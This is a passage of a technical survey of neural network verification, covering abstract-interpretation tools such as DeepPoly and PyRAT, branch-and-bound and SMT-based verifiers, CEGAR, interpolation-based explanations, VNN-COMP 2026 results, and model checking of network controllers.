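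AI2, which Timon Gehr, Martin Vechev and colleagues published in 2018, applied the existing domains to networks with few changes. It handled a ReLU like an "if" in a program, cutting the shape in two where the ReLU's input is zero, setting the output to zero in the negative part, and joining the parts. AI2 proved robustness for convolutional networks that the solver-based tools of the time could not handle. But cutting and joining lost precision at each neuron, because part of a zonotope is not generally a zonotope, and two zonotopes have no unique smallest zonotope that covers both.

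The same group soon replaced these steps. DeepZ, also from 2018, introduced a direct ReLU transformer that adds one new noise symbol. In 2019, Gagandeep Singh, Gehr, Markus Püschel and Vechev introduced DeepPoly, which kept the linear inequalities of polyhedra but allowed only one lower and one upper expression per neuron. This restriction avoids the computationally intensive polyhedron operations, and back-substitution needs little more than matrix multiplication.

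Machine learning researchers published CROWN in 2018, and Lemesle and colleagues call its domain mathematically equivalent to DeepPoly's. The machine learning researchers propagated linear inequalities through layers and the program analysis researchers simplified polyhedra, but they arrived at practically the same bounds.

The definition of soundness and the layer-by-layer guarantee therefore carried over unchanged from programs. Researchers rebuilt the treatment of branches and, because a network has thousands of closely connected variables, the representation of the sets. Some network tools still use the older libraries directly. Libra, which checks whether a classifier treats groups of people fairly, can use domains from APRON alongside DeepPoly's. In *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*, Urban (2025) also teaches program analysis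 and machine learning verification in one lecture course.

### PyRAT

CEA List, the French research institute behind Frama-C, has developed PyRAT since 2019 and hosts its repository on the Frama-C project's server. Frama-C supplied the intervals in the ESBMC experiments of 2021. CEA-List's *PyRAT wins formal verification competition* describes the tool as conventional abstract interpretation with optimisations for networks, such as parallel computation on graphics processors. According to CEA-List's *Reliable neural network AIs, guaranteed* (2022), one early user was the energy engineering company Technip Energies, which asked the institute for help in making networks reliable enough for critical systems.

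Before analysing the network, PyRAT runs it on random inputs and on adversarial inputs (chosen to provoke a wrong answer). If any of these inputs violates the property, PyRAT stops, since the property is false. Otherwise, it propagates several kinds of shape through the network at the same time and intersects the results. For the small network, intersecting the interval [0, 4] with the zonotope's range [−1, 3] gives [0, 3].

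Zonotopes are particularly useful when a property compares two outputs, as local robustness does. Lemesle and colleagues give an example in which the property is y0 ≤ y1 and the analysis ends with

y0 = 3ε0 + 2ε1 − 2 and y1 = ε0 + 2ε1.

The property holds because the difference between the outputs is 2ε0 − 2, which is never positive. The outputs' separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so they are not enough to prove it. PyRAT adds a layer to the network to compute such differences between outputs.

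It also rewrites some operations into forms that its domains handle better. Image networks often take the maximum of neighbouring values, and an earlier tool had replaced this with

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b).

If b can be positive or negative, the last two ReLUs each require a noise symbol, although together they always equal b. PyRAT uses max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b instead. Both formulas give the same result in ordinary execution, but PyRAT's gives tighter bounds.

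Constrained zonotopes improve precision further. They keep the noise symbols but add linear conditions, for instance that the output of a ReLU is at least 0 and at least its input. Suppose an output is y = β + Σ_j α_j·ε_j and the conditions are Σ_j A_kj·ε_j + b_k ≥ 0. Then for any multipliers λ_k ≥ 0,

y ≥ β − Σ_k λ_k·b_k − Σ_j |α_j − Σ_k λ_k·A_kj|.

The formula subtracts a non-negative multiple of each condition from y, which cannot raise y, and then takes the minimum of the result. In the small network, the conditions h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0 tighten the lower bound on y. With both multipliers at 0, the formula gives the old bound of −1. With both at 1/2 it gives −1/2, and with both at 1 it gives 0, the true minimum. The upper bound remains 3, for the reason already given. PyRAT searches for good multipliers by gradient ascent. It can stop at any point because every choice gives a valid bound,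 whereas a standard optimisation solver may return a bound that rounding has made slightly wrong.

PyRAT can also represent ReLU networks exactly with hybrid zonotopes, in which some noise symbols can only be −1 or 1. Computing a bound then requires solving an optimisation problem with many yes-or-no choices, and Lemesle and colleagues report that this works only for small networks so far.

PyRAT's rounding-safe mode uses the outward rounding described earlier. It runs only on CPUs because PyRAT cannot change the rounding mode on a GPU, so users must choose between this protection and the speed that large networks require. Even on a CPU, the bounds apply to the network as computed in real arithmetic, so Szász and colleagues' objection about deployed networks still applies.

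### ACT

ACT (Abstract Constraint Transformation) comes from Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui at the University of New South Wales. Its code is in the same online collection as SVF, an analyser that tracks how values and pointers move through C and C++ programs. Like a program analyser, ACT has a front end that translates different network and property formats into one internal representation, and a back end that runs the abstract analysis on it. The back end generates constraints separately from solving them, as the developers explain in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

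ACT also runs the network on concrete sample inputs and tests whether the observed values lie within the computed abstract bounds. Suppose a programmer forgot the constant term in the ReLU's upper bound and wrote h1 ≤ 0.5·s instead of h1 ≤ 0.5·s + 1. At the input (1, 0), s and h1 are both 1, but the faulty bound allows h1 to be at most 0.5, so a single run on this input exposes the bug even if the final verdict is correct.

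Such a check can find errors but cannot rule them out, since a faulty bound may fail only for inputs outside the sample. The VNN-COMP 2026 organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect or without a valid counterexample, including three on ACAS Xu.

The platform also includes a fuzzer, a testing tool that repeatedly modifies inputs and looks for violations. Earlier fuzzers typically process one input at a time. In *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Zhang and Sui process many properties and inputs together in one array. On three categories of benchmarks, their method tested up to 40 times as many inputs per second as a sequential version and found about four times as many violations in the same time. Fuzzing cannot prove that a property holds, but when it finds a violation, the analyser no longer needs to attempt a proof of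 that property.

### Generating analysers from a specification

Researchers usually design an analyser one neuron at a time, as in the formulas above, but fast code has to process whole layers as arrays. Writing that code takes expertise in both abstract interpretation and array programming, and existing libraries offer only a fixed set of domains. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a small language of the same name, from the University of Illinois, in which a researcher writes only the neuron-level rules. Gagandeep Singh, one of DeepPoly's designers, is among its developers.

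The full DeepPoly analysis takes about 20 lines. In simplified notation, its rule for a ReLU with input x returns the two numerical bounds followed by the two linear ones:

```
if l > 0:    (l, u, x, x)
if u < 0:    (0, 0, 0, 0)
otherwise:   (0, u, 0, u*(x - l)/(u - l))
```

Because the rules are so short, a companion tool, ProveSound, can check their soundness automatically. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) also generates the rules. When ProveSound rejects a candidate, the counterexamples help estimate how far the candidate is from sound, and this score guides the search.

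ConstraintFlow could not originally run an analysis on a real network. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) made this possible in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* with Neuton, a compiler that turns the neuron-level rules into array operations. Array libraries automatically combine arrays of different sizes, but they can do so in the wrong way. Multiplying the list (1, 2) by a 2 × 2 table of ones can produce the rows (1, 2) and (1, 2), or the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). Both versions run without an error, but only one matches the rule. Neuton infers the right one from the role of each dimension in the specification.

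Another difficulty is memory. A table of linear bounds has a column for every neuron in the network, but each bound usually refers to neurons in only one layer, so most entries are empty. Neuton stores only the blocks that contain data. Without this format and other optimisations, the generated code ran 30 times slower on average, and it crashed or timed out in many cases that Neuton could handle.

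Singh and colleagues tested eight analyses on 32 networks. Four were established methods, including DeepZ and DeepPoly, and for these Neuton's code was competitive in speed with hand-written libraries. Two others had been described but not implemented, and the last two were new. One of the new analyses, SkipPoly, was as precise as DeepPoly on all 32 networks and at least as fast on half of them. Researchers can now try such variants by editing a specification.

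*Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, November 2026) presented Scepter, which specialises the generated code to one network architecture. In a network with a convolution, a ReLU layer and a second convolution, where each convolution combines three neighbouring values, back-substitution relates an output first to three ReLUs and then to five inputs. This pattern is the same for all weights and input regions, but a general analyser works it out again in every analysis. Scepter works it out once and produces a program that only computes the numbers. This is close to partial evaluation, a long-established technique for specialising a general program to the part of its input that stays fixed.

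The speed-ups below are averages over the networks that both systems could analyse. Auto_LiRPA is the library that α,β-CROWN builds on, GPUPoly and IVAN are other hand-written implementations, and ERAN is the ETH group's library.

| Analysis | Compared with | Processor | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | auto_LiRPA | Graphics | 5.69 times |
| DeepPoly | GPUPoly | Graphics | 6.57 times |
| DeepPoly | IVAN | Graphics | 22.3 times |
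| Eight analyses | Neuton | Graphics | 11.9 to 44.4 times |
| DeepPoly | ERAN | CPU | 87.4 times |
| DeepZ | ERAN | CPU | 522 times |

Scepter also completed DeepPoly's analysis of two image classifiers, ResNet50 with 2.94 million neurons and VGG-16 with 13.6 million. The largest network that any of the other DeepPoly implementations finished analysing had about 968,000 neurons.

Scepter computes the same bounds as the general analyser, so a completed analysis may still fail to prove a property. On the small network, DeepPoly would still give only y ≤ 3. Scepter's speed helps when a verifier splits a problem into many cases and analyses the same network in each. With the same splitting procedure and 25 seconds per property, Scepter proved 68 properties for which auto_LiRPA ran out of time. Singh and colleagues proved that specialisation leaves the bounds unchanged in exact arithmetic, but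 their proof does not cover rounding on the graphics processor.

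## Search by cases: solvers, learned conflicts and refinement

Linear bounds prove only y ≤ 3 for the small network because they cover the on and off states of each ReLU with a single shape. To prove a tighter bound, a verifier has to treat the two states as separate cases. Once it fixes a ReLU as on or off, the triangle around the ReLU's graph shrinks to a straight line, and the approximation at that neuron becomes exact. But each ReLU split this way can double the number of cases. Complete verifiers therefore depend on skipping most of the cases, and several of their methods for this come from SMT solvers and software model checkers.

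### 3-SAT as a network

The input to the 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses, each joining three variables or negated variables with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The SAT networks of NeuroCodeBench encode each clause as one ReLU, so "x1 or not x2 or x3" becomes ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3).

To rule out fractional inputs, Manino and colleagues require

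x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0, for x between 0 and 1.

For x ≤ 1/2, the ReLU outputs 0 and the left side is x, so only x = 0 satisfies the condition. For x > 1/2, the left side is x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, so only x = 1 satisfies it.

The faulty check in the 2017 proof was ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) ≤ ε for a small ε. At x = 1/2, both ReLUs output 0, so the check accepts a value that is neither 0 nor 1. With every variable at 1/2, any three-part clause gives ReLU(1 − 1.5) = 0, so the network would report every 3-SAT formula as satisfiable. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) reports that Katz and colleagues had already repaired this step in an extended version of their paper, before the NeuroCodeBench gadget, but had not repaired the argument that the problem is in NP.

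Sälzer and Lange's repair uses the activation pattern as the certificate, but it also shows that a counterexample would have worked. The linear program for a fixed pattern has rational coefficients, so if it is solvable, it has a solution short enough to serve as a certificate. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains NP-hard if the weights and biases take only three values: one negative, zero and one positive. Real networks easily meet that condition. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, however, the problem takes only polynomial time, so the difficulty comes from the number of cases.

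Linear bounds do not help with the gadget. Its ReLU has an input between −1 and 1, so the usual upper bound on its output is exactly x. The bounds therefore allow x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be 0 for any x, which is the same mistake as in the flawed proof. A verifier can exclude x = 1/2 only by splitting on that ReLU or by analysing several neurons together.

The 2026 edition of VNN-COMP included 100 networks of this type, half of them built from formulas with no solution. In Ladner and colleagues' results, eight tools found all 50 counterexamples, each of which requires only one input that violates the property. A proof has to cover every case, and only four of the eight tools proved all 50 true properties. PyRAT proved 39, ACT proved one, and NNV and n2v (two tools from Vanderbilt University) proved none.

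### Three cases for the small network

Branch and bound alternates two steps. The verifier computes a bound for the current case, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the case in two and repeats. For the property y ≤ 2.5, where 3 is too loose, it can start by splitting on h1:

| Case | Upper bound on y | Largest value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 off | 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 | 2 | Proved |
| h1 on | 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 | 3 | Split on h2 |
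| h1 on, h2 on | 2·x1 | 2 | Proved |
| h1 on, h2 off | x1 + x2 | 2 | Proved |

The verifier proves the property with three final cases, although the network has four activation patterns. With h1 off, the bound was already enough to prove the property, so the verifier didn't need to split on h2. This avoids only one case here, but in a large network a good bound near the top of the tree can remove millions.

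A verifier can also split the inputs, as PyRAT does for small networks. If it halves the range of x1, the bound is 4/3 for negative x1 and 8/3 for positive x1. Halving the positive part gives 1.8 and 2.4, so three cases are again enough. Splitting x2 instead takes four cases, which is why verifiers spend computation on choosing what to split.

Unlike ReLU splitting, input splitting can fail to prove a property that holds with no margin. One such property is y ≤ 2, which the three ReLU cases already prove. With input splitting, the box that contains the corner x1 = x2 = 1 always includes points where h2 is on and points where it is off, so the bound stays slightly above 2 however small the box becomes. Input splitting is also less useful for networks with many inputs. ACAS Xu has only five, but an image may have 3,072, and halving the range of one of them hardly changes the output bound.

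### α,β-CROWN

α,β-CROWN, mainly from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines branch and bound with linear bounds that it computes on a graphics processor. The α stands for the adjustable slopes of the bounds. The β stands for multipliers that bring the conditions of the current case into the calculation.

Consider the output y + x2 in the case where h1 is off. The linear bound is

h2 + x2 ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1 + x2 = 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1,

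which can reach 2. But h1 is off only where x1 + x2 ≤ 0, and the bound has not used this fact. Subtracting β·(x1 + x2) with β ≥ 0 cannot lower the right side anywhere in this case, so the bound remains valid. With β = 0.5 the inputs cancel and the bound drops to 1, the true maximum. PyRAT's constrained zonotopes use conditions in the same way. α,β-CROWN tunes the multipliers just as it tunes the slopes, so it doesn't have to solve a linear program for every case.

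For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can instead pass the problem to a solver for mixed integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange describe the translation. A ReLU with input s becomes

s = h − t, 0 ≤ h ≤ M·(1 − z), 0 ≤ t ≤ M·z, z = 0 or 1,

where M is at least as large as any value |s| can take. If z = 0, then t is 0 and h equals s, so the ReLU is on. If z = 1, then h is 0 and the ReLU is off. In the small network M is 2. If the solver temporarily allows z to be a fraction, the constraints combine to give h ≤ 0.5·s + 1, which is the upper line that zonotopes and DeepPoly use. A smaller M gives a tighter line, so α,β-CROWN first computes good bounds for every neuron and then builds the program.

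A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign over the whole region needs no case split, so the number of such stable ReLUs matters more than the size of the network. ReluSplitter, one of the 2026 benchmarks, makes this visible. Its designers rewrite networks into larger ones that compute the same function with fewer stable ReLUs. To see how this is possible, take a ReLU whose input z lies between 1 and 3. It always outputs z, but so does

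ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

in which either ReLU can be on or off. The benchmark contains 96 true properties, some on original networks and some on rewritten ones. α,β-CROWN proved all of them. SuperSimple, which uses similar bounds but never splits, proved 28.

### DPLL(T) and learned conflicts

SMT solvers such as Z3 also search by cases, using a scheme called DPLL(T). The letters stand for Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, whose work in the early 1960s led to the underlying search method, and T stands for a theory such as linear arithmetic. The solver first replaces every arithmetic condition with a true-or-false variable. For a network, the variable p_i can mean "ReLU i is on". It then runs a loop:

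1. Choose a value for one of the variables.
2. Derive whatever other values the clauses now force.
3. Ask the theory solver whether the chosen conditions are consistent with the arithmetic.
4. If they are not, find the choices responsible, and add a clause that forbids that combination.
5. Go back to a point where the new clause forces a different choice, and continue.

If every variable has a value and the arithmetic is consistent, the solver has found a counterexample. If it reaches a conflict and has no choice left to undo, no counterexample exists.

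On the small network, the solver might first choose "h1 off". The theory solver finds y ≤ 2, which contradicts the negated property y > 2.5, so the solver learns the clause "p1", which forces h1 on. The bound is now 3, which does not rule out y > 2.5, so the solver must also choose a case for h2. Choosing "h2 on" gives y ≤ 2 and another conflict, from which the solver learns "not p1 or not p2". Since p1 is true, this forces h2 off, which also leads to a conflict. No choices remain, so the property holds. The search visits the same three cases as branch and bound.

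Learned clauses become useful in larger networks. Suppose the solver has fixed ten other ReLUs before it tries h1. Plain case splitting might have to refute "h1 off" separately for all 1,024 combinations of the ten. If the solver can show that the ten played no part in the conflict, it learns "p1" once and the clause applies throughout the search. This can be difficult to show. When a linear program has no solution, some weighted sum of its constraints gives a contradiction, and any constraint with weight zero was not needed. A looser analysis that mixes information from every neuron may include all eleven choices in the conflict, and the learned clause then excludes only that one combination.

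### Reluplex, Marabou and NeuralSAT

An ordinary SMT solver can use this loop on a network by treating each ReLU as an "or" between two linear conditions. Reluplex, a solver by Katz and colleagues, postpones most of the choices between these conditions. It extends the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, by storing the input and output of each ReLU as two variables and temporarily allowing the output to differ from the ReLU of the input.

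In simplified form, Reluplex could find a counterexample to y ≤ 1.5 as follows. Since y must exceed 1.5, the solver sets h1 and y to 1.6, with everything else at 0. The linear equations hold, but h1 should be ReLU(x1 + x2), which is 0. To repair this, the solver raises x1 to 1 and x2 to 0.6. Now x1 − x2 is 0.4 while h2 is still 0, so it raises h2 to 0.4, which brings y to 2. All the values now agree, and (1, 0.6) is a counterexample. The solver never had to choose whether a ReLU was on or off, because Reluplex splits on a ReLU only after repairing it too many times.

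*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) describes Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, as combining SMT solving with linear programming and handling ReLUs by case splitting and relaxation.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, keeps the DPLL(T) loop but replaces the theory solver's exact linear arithmetic with an abstraction of the network. The solver uses this abstraction to check whether the current choices can still lead to a violation. The check is fast on large networks, but finding no conflict is inconclusive because the abstraction may be too loose, so the search continues with another split. Once every ReLU is fixed, the network is affine and a linear program can decide the case.

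Researchers carried the loop of guessing, checking and learning over from software verification to neural networks almost unchanged, rebuilding only the theory solver. This suggests that CBMC and ESBMC perform poorly on network code more because of the arithmetic inside the loop than because of the loop itself.

Branch and bound explores the same tree as DPLL(T) but, in its basic form, carries no information from a finished case to the others. Because the cases are independent, a graphics processor can bound large batches of them at once. Conflict learning suits a search that follows one branch at a time. α,β-CROWN has recently recovered some of the benefit of conflict learning through BICCOS, a component that infers cutting planes (extra linear constraints) from the branch-and-bound search. A learned conflict can be written as a linear inequality, which bound-based tools can add to their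 calculations. For example, in the notation of the mixed integer program, the clause "h1 and h2 are not both on" becomes z1 + z2 ≥ 1.

### Merging neurons and restoring them

A verifier can also replace the network with a smaller one instead of splitting the problem into easier ones. The idea comes from counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a standard technique in software model checking. A model checker replaces the program with a coarse model that allows every real behaviour and some impossible ones. If the model satisfies the property, so does the program. If it does not, the tool replays the counterexample on the program. The search ends if the counterexample is real; otherwise, the model needs more detail.

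In a network, the detail consists of neurons. Elboher and colleagues use a method from CORA, a verification toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. The method finds neurons in a layer with similar output ranges, removes them, and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. Suppose three neurons always output between 0.9 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer weights them by 2, −1 and 1. Together they contribute between 1.7 and 2.1, so the method can replace them with the interval [1.7, 2.1]. The reduced network outputs a range instead of a single number, and this range always contains the original network's output.

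The verification then proceeds as in CEGAR:

1. Merge neurons to obtain a smaller network.
2. Check the property on it with any verifier.
3. If the property holds there, it also holds for the original network.
4. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run it on the original network, and report it if it is genuine.
5. Otherwise restore some of the merged neurons and return to step 2.

Merging does not help on the small network. Merging h1 and h2 replaces both with the interval [0, 2] and gives y the range [0, 4] for every input. A verifier could then report (0, 0) as a counterexample to y ≤ 2.5, although the true output there is 0. Restoring h1 alone still allows y = 4 at (1, 1), so refinement must also restore h2, which brings back the original network. Merging works when many neurons barely vary over the input region. Their ranges depend on the region, so a new property may need a new reduced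 network.

In software model checking, a false counterexample usually shows which detail is missing. Elboher and colleagues' refinement step takes only the two networks as input, so the counterexample triggers a refinement but does not guide it. Their paper describes work in progress and reports no measurements, so it does not show how often the loop beats verifying the full network directly.

### Craig interpolation

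Software model checkers often find the missing detail by Craig interpolation. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, an interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that occur in both A and B. It keeps the part of A that matters for the contradiction.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) uses interpolants to explain why a network classified an input as it did. Formula A fixes the exact input values, and formula B is the condition that the network gives some other class. The two contradict each other and share only the input variables, so the interpolant describes a region around the input in which the class provably stays the same.

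For example, suppose the small network puts an input in the class "low" when y ≤ 1.5. It classifies (0, 0) as low. One possible interpolant is x1 ≤ 0.5. A larger region is

x1 ≤ 0.75 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.5 and x1 − x2 ≤ 1.5,

which covers every "low" input in the square. Earlier methods with formal guarantees give each input its own interval. They could report x1 ≤ 0.5 with any x2, or x1 ≤ 0.75 with x2 between −0.75 and 0.75, but no set of separate intervals can express the trade-off between the two inputs.

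The group built a tool on OpenSMT2, an SMT solver that produces interpolants, and compared it with two existing kinds of explanation on a network that predicts heart attack risk. The network has 13 inputs and one hidden layer of 50 neurons. An abductive explanation lists inputs whose exact values are enough to guarantee the class, and an interval explanation then widens those values into ranges. The averages per patient were:

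| Explanation | Solver calls | Inputs not fixed to one value | Inequalities | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 13 | 38% | 8.1 | 0.08 |
| Interval | 40.4 | 79% | 9.3 | 0.53 |
| Interpolant | 1 | 100% | 51 | 0.04 |

Interpolation was fastest because a single proof yields the whole region, whereas the other methods query a verifier repeatedly. It didn't always give a larger region. When the researchers compared interpolants with interval explanations, neither region contained the other. Generalising an interval explanation did give a strictly larger region, and took 2.53 seconds per patient.

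An explanation with 51 inequalities over 13 inputs is hard to read. Removing every unnecessary inequality cut one set of explanations from 51 inequalities to 3.8 on average, but raised the time from 0.04 to almost 17 seconds. This step timed out on the two larger networks, which classify obesity levels and handwritten digits. The explanations also depended on the interpolation algorithm. One algorithm always returned only the original input, which is a valid interpolant but explains nothing, and another produced more than 67,000 inequalities per digit.

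Labbaf and colleagues also compared how their interpolation method and VeriX, an abductive tool, scale on digit images. VeriX makes one query per pixel, so its running time rose steeply as the images grew from 10 × 10 to 50 × 50 pixels, while interpolation time stayed fairly stable. With more layers, interpolation slowed more than VeriX did. The researchers attribute this to OpenSMT2, which has no optimisations for networks. OpenSMT2 is a general solver, like those that CBMC and ESBMC use.

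### VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is a competition that runs neural network verifiers on the same problems, using cloud machines of equal cost. In 2026, 13 tools entered, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, none for no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong one. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, so the highest possible total is 2,400.

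| Place | Tool | Score | Proved | Counterexamples | Wrong or no valid counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
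| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. An extended track with six more benchmarks had the same top three, and α,β-CROWN scored the full 600 points there. Ladner and colleagues conclude that, as in the previous year, the best tools combine linear bounds on graphics processors with branch and bound.

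Of NeuralSAT's 94 errors, 86 came from one benchmark of sentence classifiers and the other eight from SoundnessBench, which contains deliberately hidden counterexamples. If the tool had given no answer in those 94 cases, it would have scored about 1,866 points and finished third. Its developers also used no benchmark-specific settings, which put it at a disadvantage because the competition lets teams tune their tools. Agate's developer blames a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.

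ACT's best result is doubtful. It reported proofs of all 200 robustness properties in a benchmark of vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models), where no other tool proved more than 123. No tool refuted these answers, so they received full points. But the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that the set may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The 200 reported proofs reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the transformer benchmark from 100 to 61.5 but did not change the order of the top three.

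The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, Vibecheck 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT 15 each. Some of these properties let only a single pixel change, which leaves most ReLUs stable. Some much smaller networks were harder to verify. A benchmark on the stability of a drone controller uses a network that the organisers list at 275 parameters. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of its 68 true properties, and both proved all of them. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers, which have one to two million parameters, most of them restricted to +1 or −1, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties.

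*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools under the same points system, with α,β-CROWN first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same code version for NeuralSAT. If that is correct, NeuralSAT fell to fourth place in 2026 because the benchmarks and competing tools changed, while its own code did not.

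One of those rivals, Vibecheck, did not exist the year before. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. Vibecheck combines known techniques, including zonotopes, tuned linear bounds and mixed integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that its developers call "maybe new". Bak had previously written nnenum, which follows the possible paths through a network much as symbolic execution follows paths through a program. An updated version of nnenum, running without a graphics processor, finished eleventh in 2026.

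Vibecheck shows that a coding agent can now assemble published verification methods into a tool that nearly matches one built by a large team over several years. Its code may still contain errors. The evidence that its 1,947 proofs are correct is that none of the other twelve tools produced a valid counterexample to any of them.

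## Model checking over states and time

The verifiers at VNN-COMP analyse a single pass through a network. A controller such as ACAS Xu runs its network repeatedly, and each output influences the next input. Decisions that look sensible individually can therefore lead to a collision, as Bak and Tran found with the early prototype. Model checkers, which chip designers have used for decades, verify systems that keep running.

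### States, steps and temporal properties

A model checker works on a transition system, which has a set of states, one or more initial states, and the permitted steps between states. For a taxi on a grid, a state could record the taxi's position, the fuel left and whether a passenger is on board. An execution is an endless sequence of states, each linked to the next by a permitted step. A state is reachable if some execution from an initial state visits it. To find all reachable states, a model checker can start from the initial states and repeatedly add the states one step away until no new ones appear. This search always ends if the system has finitely many states.

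A temporal property is a statement about whole executions. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Model Checking*, write such properties in linear temporal logic (LTL), which has four main operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X p | p holds after the next step |
| G p | p holds at all times |
| F p | p holds at some time |
| p U q | q holds at some time, and p holds until then |

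For the taxi, G (fuel > 0) means that the tank never runs empty, and F delivered means that the passenger eventually arrives. A taxi that stays at the filling station forever satisfies the first property but not the second. A counterexample to G (fuel > 0) is a finite path to an empty tank. F delivered is a liveness property, one that requires something to happen eventually, and its counterexamples are infinite executions, such as one in which the taxi drives in circles forever.

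*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses the term "step-wise" for checks of a single decision, such as checking that a robot's network never selects "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. A network verifier can prove this without a model of how the robot moves. It cannot prove on its own that a taxi never runs out of fuel, because that depends on a sequence of decisions. That proof also needs a model of the taxi's surroundings, and it holds only as far as the model is accurate.

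### FANNet: noise as state

*FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) was an early project that applied a general model checker to a neural network, although the problem involved no change over time. It translated a small classifier into the input language of nuXmv, a model checker that uses SAT and SMT solvers. The classifier has layers of 6, 20 and 2 nodes and distinguishes two types of leukaemia using five genetic attributes, which an automatic method selected from 7,129. It was trained on only 38 samples and correctly classified 32 of the 34 test samples.

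The researchers modelled noise as part of the state. In each iteration, nuXmv chooses a noise vector, which contains one whole-number percentage for each input, and changes the inputs by those percentages. The choice is non-deterministic, meaning that the model checker has to consider every vector in the permitted range. It then checks three properties:

- P1: without noise, the network's output matches the true label.
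- P2: with noise, the output still matches the true label.
- P3: the output matches the true label, or the noise vector is one that nuXmv has already reported.

P2 is local robustness in a different notation. The researchers started with a wide range of noise and narrowed it until P2 held for every correctly classified test sample, which happened at ±11%. P3 forces nuXmv to produce a new counterexample each time, and the researchers looked for patterns in them. Samples from the class with fewer training examples were more easily misclassified under noise, which fits the 70 to 30 imbalance in the training data. For one input node, no counterexample involved positive noise. Some samples kept their label even with 50% noise. These patterns are only suggestive because they come from a single network and 34 test samples.

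The number of states grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A noise range of ±r% in steps of 1% allows 2r + 1 values per input, so n inputs have (2r + 1)^n noise vectors. If noise can affect all six input nodes, ±11% gives 23^6, or about 148 million. Naseer and colleagues chose nuXmv's solver-based methods because binary decision diagrams, the older alternative, run out of memory on state spaces of this kind. Naseer, Osman Hasan and Muhammad Shafique later published techniques that shrink the state space and divide the input range into segments, which let them analyse larger networks, including ACAS Xu.

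FANNet is now mainly of historical interest. After nuXmv selects the noise, the network runs in a single pass, so the model checker's treatment of time adds nothing. The proof also covers only whole percentages of noise, which excludes noise of 10.5% on one input. Bound propagation covers every real value in the range with a single geometric shape.

### A network in a control loop

Time matters when a network steers a vehicle. A verifier can compute the set of states that the vehicle may occupy after one step, use it as the starting set for the next step, and continue, but errors accumulate. Suppose a controller replaces x with x − u, where the network computes u = x/2. The true value of x halves at every step. If an interval analysis starts with x between −1 and 1, it places u between −0.5 and 0.5 and the new x between −1.5 and 1.5. After 50 steps, its upper bound is about 640 million.

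The bound grows rapidly because intervals lose the dependency of the network's output u on the vehicle's state x. *NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with star sets, which closely resemble the constrained zonotopes in PyRAT. Star sets represent x and u as weighted sums of the same unknowns, which preserves the dependency from one step to the next.

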